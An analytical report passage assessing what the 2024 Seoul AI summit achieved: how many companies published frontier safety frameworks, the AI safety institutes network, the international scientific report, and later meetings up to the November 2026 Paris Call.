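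On balance, the forum was worth holding, but the pledge added little. The pledge did not weaken the Commitments, which kept their own deadline and which outside groups continued to track. The best reason for the pledge was that it could reach companies without frontier models. The organizers could have asked those companies for something small and easy to check, such as a short public report, in time for the Paris summit, on how each company labels AI-generated content.

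## What the Seoul meeting passed on to the Paris summit

A Guardian reporter at the Seoul summit counted six agreements in less than 24 hours, a large number for a meeting planned as an interim review. The six presumably included the three government texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

However, the number of texts is weak evidence that a meeting achieved much. Organizers can raise it by splitting one document into two, and the leaders could as easily have adopted their declaration and its annex as a single text. In such a count, the pledge equals the Commitments, although it is much vaguer. The speed is also misleading, because officials had negotiated the government texts over the previous weeks and only the announcements fell within a day. What people later did because of the summit's agreements is a more useful measure.

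### A definition of momentum

CSIS concluded that Seoul had "succeeded in its goal to continue momentum" after Bletchley, but did not explain how to tell. One definition outsiders can check is that a summit passes on momentum if someone leaves it with a task that has a definite product and due date, completes the task, and would have done so later or not at all without the summit. The last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without Seoul. The best evidence is what people had already started by May 2024 and when they finished it.

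At the end of the summit, the UK government listed three tasks due by the Paris summit. Companies that had not yet published safety frameworks would do so, Yoshua Bengio's team would publish the next version of its scientific report, and governments would develop proposals on when AI risks become severe. Governments also wanted to link their AI safety institutes in a network, but set no date for doing so.

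The governments did not complete their task of setting shared thresholds for severe risk, and they still have none. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, both quoted by METR, leave each company to define its own thresholds.

### How many companies published a framework

Sixteen companies had promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. About ten did so in time or within a few weeks. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, but two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the Commitments only days before Paris. The other ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's framework was still a draft.

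Of the six remaining original signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that METR could list. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. It was awkward for the French hosts that Mistral, one of France's leading AI companies, had missed a deadline tied to the Paris summit.

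The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and found that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Comparing this with METR's count suggests that about four companies published a framework that fell short. These include Meta and xAI, which The Midas Project names among the failures. The group gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one group's opinion, but the number of Fs matches the number of original signatories that METR lists as having no framework.

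The count hardly changed after that. In December 2025, METR's list showed that the same twelve companies had published frameworks and the same eight signatories had not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight included all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. The index covers nine companies and leaves out IBM, Samsung, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, so one of those four could have published since December. The best-supported figure for late 2026 is therefore still ten of the original 16 signatories.

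### What the frameworks contain

Publication is an easy test to pass, because a company could publish a framework that lacks the most important parts. When METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025, one element it looked for was a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. An example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The table below leaves out Magic and Nvidia.

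| What the company had published by December 2025 | Number of the original 16 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 10 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Capability thresholds | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 6 |

Naver and Cohere are the two companies without capability thresholds. They may still have kept their promise, because the Commitments allow a company to define intolerable risk in other ways. The last row matters more, because the promise to stop was the strongest part of the Commitments. Only six companies had set conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

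The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that four of those six, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. It traces Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. The companies had promised in Seoul to keep improving their methods, but each can revise its policy without outside approval, so it can also remove a promise.

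Other revisions made the frameworks more thorough. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and models used only inside the company. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks. The institute recorded that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into effect, while Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were still doing so. These judgements rest partly on the companies' own reports.

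### Whether the companies would have published anyway

Some companies had already adopted safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and Ritchie and colleagues write that the Commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even before Seoul, the British government had obtained such documents by asking for them. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, reports that the six leading AI companies released their safety policies at the government's request on 27 October 2023, the week before the Bletchley summit. The government issued a list of 42 practices for such companies the same day.

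The case for crediting Seoul therefore rests on the other seven companies: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The best evidence is the timing. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. METR had already counted twelve by March, so at least seven companies must have announced theirs in the first three months of the year, assuming both counts cover the same companies. METR then added no companies to its list for the rest of 2025. The dates would probably be more spread out if the companies had been working at their own pace, so the cluster around the Paris summit suggests that the deadline mattered.

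New laws are the main alternative explanation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the biggest American companies would eventually have had to write one. But California enacted the law in September 2025, after the rush to publish, so it explains the later revisions better than the first versions. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. For the largest companies, the Seoul summit probably brought publication forward by about a year. It may have made more difference to smaller companies such as Cohere, which might have been too small for the law to cover.

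The summit may also have helped shape those rules. Velasco and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice built on commitments from the summits. This is plausible, since companies and regulators already had the published frameworks to work from. But the idea of a frontier safety policy is older than the Seoul summit, as METR says it introduced the concept in 2023.

In China, the wording of the Commitments spread further than the practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the people who drew up the Commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. Chinese companies later made their own AI Safety Commitments, which METR describes as mirroring the Seoul ones. But in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

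### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments moved quickly on the network despite having no deadline. Officials met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the leaders adopted the Statement of Intent, to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose mission statement describes it as "affirming and building on" the Seoul text.

The network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but did not become separate members. Kenya joined although it had signed only the Ministerial Statement in Seoul. Its membership made the network slightly less dominated by wealthy countries than the leaders' session had been.

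The members planned to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and to develop common ways to test it, perhaps through joint exercises. They also planned to look for shared ways to interpret test results and to pass on information and tools to countries outside the network. All four plans include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share anything it preferred to keep private.

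In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government presented the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

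The new name describes the network's current work fairly well. In July 2026, its members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent organizations that test AI models, and it covers how to choose a benchmark, make results from different tests comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and find errors. Individual members have also published advice. The Canadian institute, for example, argues that evaluators should be open about how they test models but withhold details that could help someone misuse them. The network plans to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

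This technical work is useful but narrower than what governments described in Seoul. They had also hoped to share information about models and monitor incidents, but neither appears in the British account of the July meeting. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the American government had dropped its request that American companies withhold new models from the British institute. The American government had made that request even though both countries are founding members of the network.

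Of everything governments agreed in Seoul, the network depended most on the summit. Some cooperation would have happened without it, because Britain and the United States had announced their institutes at Bletchley and Britain was already making agreements with individual partners such as Canada. But two-country agreements would not have produced a common forum for ten members, and the members trace the forum to the Statement of Intent.

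Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 on the idea of a network of AI safety institutes, so their officials could launch it before the American presidency changed. Agreement would have been harder at the Paris summit in February 2025, when a new American administration was in office and declined to sign the summit's declaration.

### The scientific report

Bengio's team also met its deadline for Paris. It had published the interim report just before Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published* (2026). The team released a second full edition on 3 February 2026, shortly before the next summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It published shorter updates between the two editions.

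Governments have stayed involved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the second edition, compared with 30 nations for the first. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content.

The report has the best record of meeting its deadlines, but Seoul deserves little credit for it. Bengio and colleagues state that the nations at Bletchley mandated the series. CSIS describes the original plan as a report in two parts, so the team already expected to produce a full edition after the interim one. Without the Seoul summit, the team would probably have finished the full edition at about the same time, since the French summit would still have needed it.

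The Seoul summit gave the team a reason to publish its early findings in May 2024 and a meeting where ministers could discuss them. Governments at the summit also resolved to support future reports. This may have helped turn a two-part project into a continuing series, although the India summit gave governments another reason to want a new edition.

### Favourable and sceptical verdicts

Both CSIS and Velasco and colleagues judged Seoul a success, but they wrote before the Paris summit, when most of the tasks were still promises. CSIS based its verdict on the growing number of safety institutes and the agreement to link them. It wrote that Seoul "marks the moment" when the idea of such institutes reached significant international scale. The network's launch in San Francisco supports this judgement. But CSIS also expected governments' capacity for AI safety to increase "dramatically", and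 the network's first guidance took more than two years. CSIS did not mention the companies' Commitments among the summit's achievements.

Velasco and colleagues gave the Commitments more weight. They argued that regular meetings had been "essential for translating initial discussions into firm commitments", citing the companies' promise in Seoul to present frameworks in Paris. They also credited the summits with strengthening the position of safety teams inside AI companies, but offered no evidence that readers could check. The group was close to its subject, as it included Henry de Zoete, who had negotiated for Britain, Bengio, whose report they listed as an early achievement, and two employees of Google DeepMind. Still, the rush of frameworks in early 2025 supports their main point.

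The sceptics wrote after the deadline, when they could check what companies had done. The Midas Project reported that most companies had not done everything they promised. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release. It gave no company an overall grade above C-plus. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release about the November 2025 update, was more cautious and called the frameworks' effectiveness in practice uncertain.

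Most of this criticism is aimed at the companies rather than the summit. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, called the Commitments "an extraordinary step forward for responsible AI development" in the same press release that announced the poor grades. Robert Trager, an Oxford professor, was a primary author of the favourable memo and later sat on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. Someone can consistently think that Seoul set a worthwhile task and that companies did it badly.

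But the hosts also helped to design the task, and they set only one deadline, the Paris summit. Sixteen months after the summit, Mistral and Zhipu had still not published their frameworks.

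## Interim meetings in the summit series after Seoul

The summits kept to a six-month interval only once. Each gap since then has been longer than the one before, and no host appears to have announced another interim meeting.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Bletchley (November 2023) to Seoul (May 2024) | About six and a half months |
| Seoul to Paris (February 2025) | Nearly nine months |
| Paris to New Delhi (February 2026) | About twelve months |
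| New Delhi to Geneva (planned for 21–22 June 2027) | About sixteen months |

Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the Geneva dates on 6 July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In 2023, the organizers thought a twelve-month gap between full summits was long enough to need an interim meeting. The gap before Geneva will be sixteen months, with no interim meeting planned. Belfield expected in September 2024 that governments would hold summits "every six to twelve months". The next two intervals fell within that range, but the current one exceeds it.

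The Trust Valley Days in Lausanne, a local event, are the nearest thing to an official preparatory meeting. The Swiss government gave them the label "Road to Geneva", according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). People who work on digital trust around Lake Geneva discussed sovereignty, security and AI governance at the event. It may raise interest in the summit in Switzerland, but it does not give other governments a place to report on their promises or agree on an agenda.

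No host seems to have explained the lack of interim meetings. Most likely, there were none because nobody has the job of calling one. Each host is responsible for its own summit, and the series has no permanent staff, so a government preparing a full summit would have to organize a second event itself or find a partner to do it. Seoul may also have discouraged hosts, because a meeting planned as a video call became a two-day summit with five documents. Officials also had many other AI meetings to attend. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers several from the middle of that year.

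### The three schedules in the Oxford memo

In their memo discussing joint hosting, written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues called six-monthly summits the "current practice" and a deliberate balance between responding quickly and not overloading the organizers. Their description made the schedule sound more settled than it was, since only one interval had been about six months long.

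One argument for frequent meetings is that governments become more committed to a process when it is regular and each meeting can build on the last. But governments need enough time between summits to carry out earlier promises and prepare new ones. Without that time and steady administrative support, the meetings could become repetitive or lack substance. Frequent summits also make it harder for poorer countries to take part.

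The memo compares three schedules. In the first, governments hold one main summit a year and continue the work in between, for example through quarterly video meetings and temporary working groups. This schedule is predictable and puts the least strain on organizers. However, governments might react too slowly to a sudden advance in AI, and the schedule works only if officials stay active between summits.

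Under the second schedule, governments would hold a summit roughly every six months, and the organizers could move the date after consulting the participants. Senior politicians would meet more often than under an annual schedule, but the burden on hosts and delegations would remain heavy. Frequent changes of date would also make planning hard, as the French postponement in 2024 had shown.

Velasco and colleagues recommend the third schedule, which has a main summit each year and an interim meeting of a core group of countries in between. The group would review technical progress, discuss an interim edition of the scientific report, and prepare material for the main summit. Most governments would have to send a delegation only once a year. But the interim meeting would complicate planning and could divide governments into two classes.

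The first and third schedules are more similar than they appear, because officials could review promises in a quarterly video call as well as at an interim meeting. The third's main advantage is having one fixed occasion with named participants, which is harder to let lapse than a series of calls.

The memo is inconsistent about the format of the interim meeting. In the text, the host of the annual summit may hold it in its own country, online or elsewhere, but the table comparing the schedules lists it as in person. The summary calls such meetings "technical-ministerial", while the detailed section mentions only technical discussions. These differences would affect who could attend, because a small delegation could join a video call for almost nothing, while an in-person meeting of ministers would bring back much of the expense that the annual schedule was meant to avoid.

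Membership is the harder problem. Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of fifteen countries and the EU, chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities, concentration of experts, and authority over leading developers. The list includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America. Kenya would be outside the group even though it helped found the network of AI safety institutes.

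Switzerland is also missing from the memo's list of core members. Under the memo's rules, only core members could bid to host a summit, so Switzerland could not have won the 2027 summit unless the group had first admitted it. Velasco and colleagues offered the list only as a possibility and wanted governments to review the criteria periodically, which would allow them to correct the omission. Still, the omission shows how quickly a fixed group can exclude a country that the series later needs.

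### How the proposed meeting differs from Seoul

Fourteen of the fifteen countries the memo suggests inviting are on the official list of participants for the 2024 Seoul summit, and the other, the Netherlands, signed the Ministerial Statement. The first half of the ministers' session, on AI safety, was also similar to what the memo proposes.

The proposal omits the rest of the Seoul programme, since a technical meeting would not need a leaders' session, a new declaration or a public forum. It also includes China in the core group from the start, whereas the Seoul hosts kept China out of the leaders' session.

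A smaller meeting would probably obtain fewer promises. Velasco and colleagues themselves argue that the involvement of heads of government encouraged companies to give AI safety a higher priority, and that a summit's visibility helps negotiators secure commitments. A group of officials comparing test results would have neither advantage, and 16 companies probably would not have promised to publish safety frameworks at such a meeting. The proposed format is better suited to checking promises than to obtaining them, which is reasonable as long as the annual summit still produces meaningful commitments.

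### The institutes' network and the UN dialogue

Governments have continued to meet about AI between summits, but none of these meetings has clearly reviewed earlier promises or prepared the next summit, which are the two jobs of an interim meeting.

The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to the technical part of the memo's proposal. Its members met in San Diego about two months before the New Delhi summit and in Seoul about five months after it. They have produced guidance on testing AI models, which could help governments judge a company's claims. But they do not report whether companies have kept their promises, and no summit host appears to have asked them to prepare an agenda.

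The network is limited as a substitute because China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other non-members might feel excluded and participate less. They therefore recommended regular contact between the summits and the network rather than a merger.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can include the governments that a core group would leave out, but its size makes it badly suited to reviewing one company's safety framework. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé. The Seoul promises were also made outside the UN, so nobody was obliged to account for them there.

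The Dialogue had a small part in preparing the next summit, because Rösti used it to announce the Geneva dates. He spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries that Switzerland chaired that year. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), he also argued that AI governance must put people at the centre. He wanted the UN to set an example in its own use of AI, and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. Switzerland intends to make the participation of all countries in AI, including developing ones, a main question in 2027.

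However, these were one host's plans, and other governments did not negotiate them at the Dialogue. Many of the same officials may have been in Geneva anyway, since the AI for Good summit was held there that week, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Velasco and colleagues had suggested aligning the schedules of the summit series and the UN process, and a short review alongside the Dialogue would have been an easy way to do so.

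### The Paris Call of November 2026

The later meeting most like Seoul took place on 9 November 2026, about nine months after New Delhi and seven before Geneva. Emmanuel Macron hosted it at the Élysée Palace, and many participants joined by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that about 50 people took part. They included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. As in the Seoul leaders' session, heads of government and company executives discussed advanced AI on a call and approved a text the same day.

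The organizers did not present the meeting as part of the summit series. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand that Macron had invited European practitioners and researchers under the heading "Global Tech Thinkers". The meeting coincided with the opening of the Paris Peace Forum, an international conference. The British Prime Minister's Office described the meeting as a call in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), and reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had looked ahead to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, when AI would be at the top of the agenda. It did not mention Geneva, although Britain had started the summit series.

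The resulting declaration, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), makes three main commitments. The first is that governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will also publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which might hold testing methods and results. They recognize that the institutes' network can help make results comparable between countries.

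In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse. Governments recognize that the law needs to make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

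Third, the signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation "would help". This part revives an aim of the Seoul Statement of Intent.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society bodies, and said the declaration was still open to others. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but it left out the Japanese company Sakana AI and all the civil society bodies, leaving nine companies. The French and Dutch versions call for urgent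 results in "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits "verification".

The Paris Call meets neither test of an interim meeting. It credits the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation, but does not examine whether companies kept them. Only five of the 16 companies that made those Commitments signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

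A review could have checked whether Mistral had kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. The company had not done so when the Future of Life Institute looked in June 2026. Five months later it signed a new declaration in its home country, and the text does not mention the earlier promise. The governments had not set the risk thresholds they had planned in Seoul either, and the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, according to Stanciuc.

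The signatories also did not prepare for the next summit, in Geneva. They set no date for reviewing their new promises and did not mention the summit. The participants in November did not ask the Swiss hosts to put the Paris Call on the agenda, but the hosts could still do so, and the Call's proposal for a common evaluation framework would be a natural subject for a full summit.

Groups outside government, such as METR and The Midas Project, have done most of the reviewing. Their work is independent of the hosts and probably more critical than a diplomatic review would be. However, none of these groups can call a company before the governments it made its promise to and ask what happened.

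### Proposals for a secretariat and a fixed schedule

The most developed plan for reform is still the one Velasco and colleagues published in 2025. They proposed both interim meetings and a secretariat. The two proposals support each other, since more frequent meetings require more preparation. A secretariat could handle logistics and communications and track commitments between summits.

They considered three versions. In the lightest, each host would do the work with a small working group, much as hosts do now. In the most formal, an international organization would house a secretariat fully independent of the host. They preferred a compromise, in which a small core team would stay on from one summit to the next and work alongside staff appointed by each host. The core team could grow if the series grew.

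The memo also includes the main objections. A permanent body would cost money, and governments would have to give up some of their freedom to run a summit as they like, which is part of the appeal of hosting. A leader who can shape an event around national priorities has more reason to spend time on it and to persuade other leaders to come, so standard procedures could weaken the political interest the series depends on. Velasco and colleagues thought that keeping this interest would matter more than any particular design.

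This objection is strong against a secretariat that sets the agenda but weak against one that only keeps records. Two or three people could maintain the list of promises, note which had been kept, and pass it to the next host without limiting what that host did. They could also have published a single text and list of signatories for the Paris Call. Governments may also hesitate for the less creditable reason that such a record would include their own missed promises.

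Under the memo's more ambitious plan for the agenda, three successive hosts would coordinate their summits through a roadmap covering several years. Velasco and colleagues modelled this on the European Council, where three presidencies share an 18-month programme. The roadmap would let participants prepare earlier, but larger countries might dominate it, and a host would find it harder to respond to new developments. Because AI changes so fast, this last problem is serious, and the hosts would have to revise the roadmap often.

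Switzerland is preparing its summit mainly through its own government. In August 2026, the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. The council expected the summit to cost nearly six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). A second in-person meeting would add to that cost, while a video call between officials would add very little.

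An interim meeting would help only if its organizers put the unfinished promises on the agenda and asked the companies and governments concerned to explain why they had not kept them. Holding more meetings would not necessarily lead to more review. Even the full summit in New Delhi did not lead Mistral or Zhipu to publish their overdue frameworks in the months that followed.
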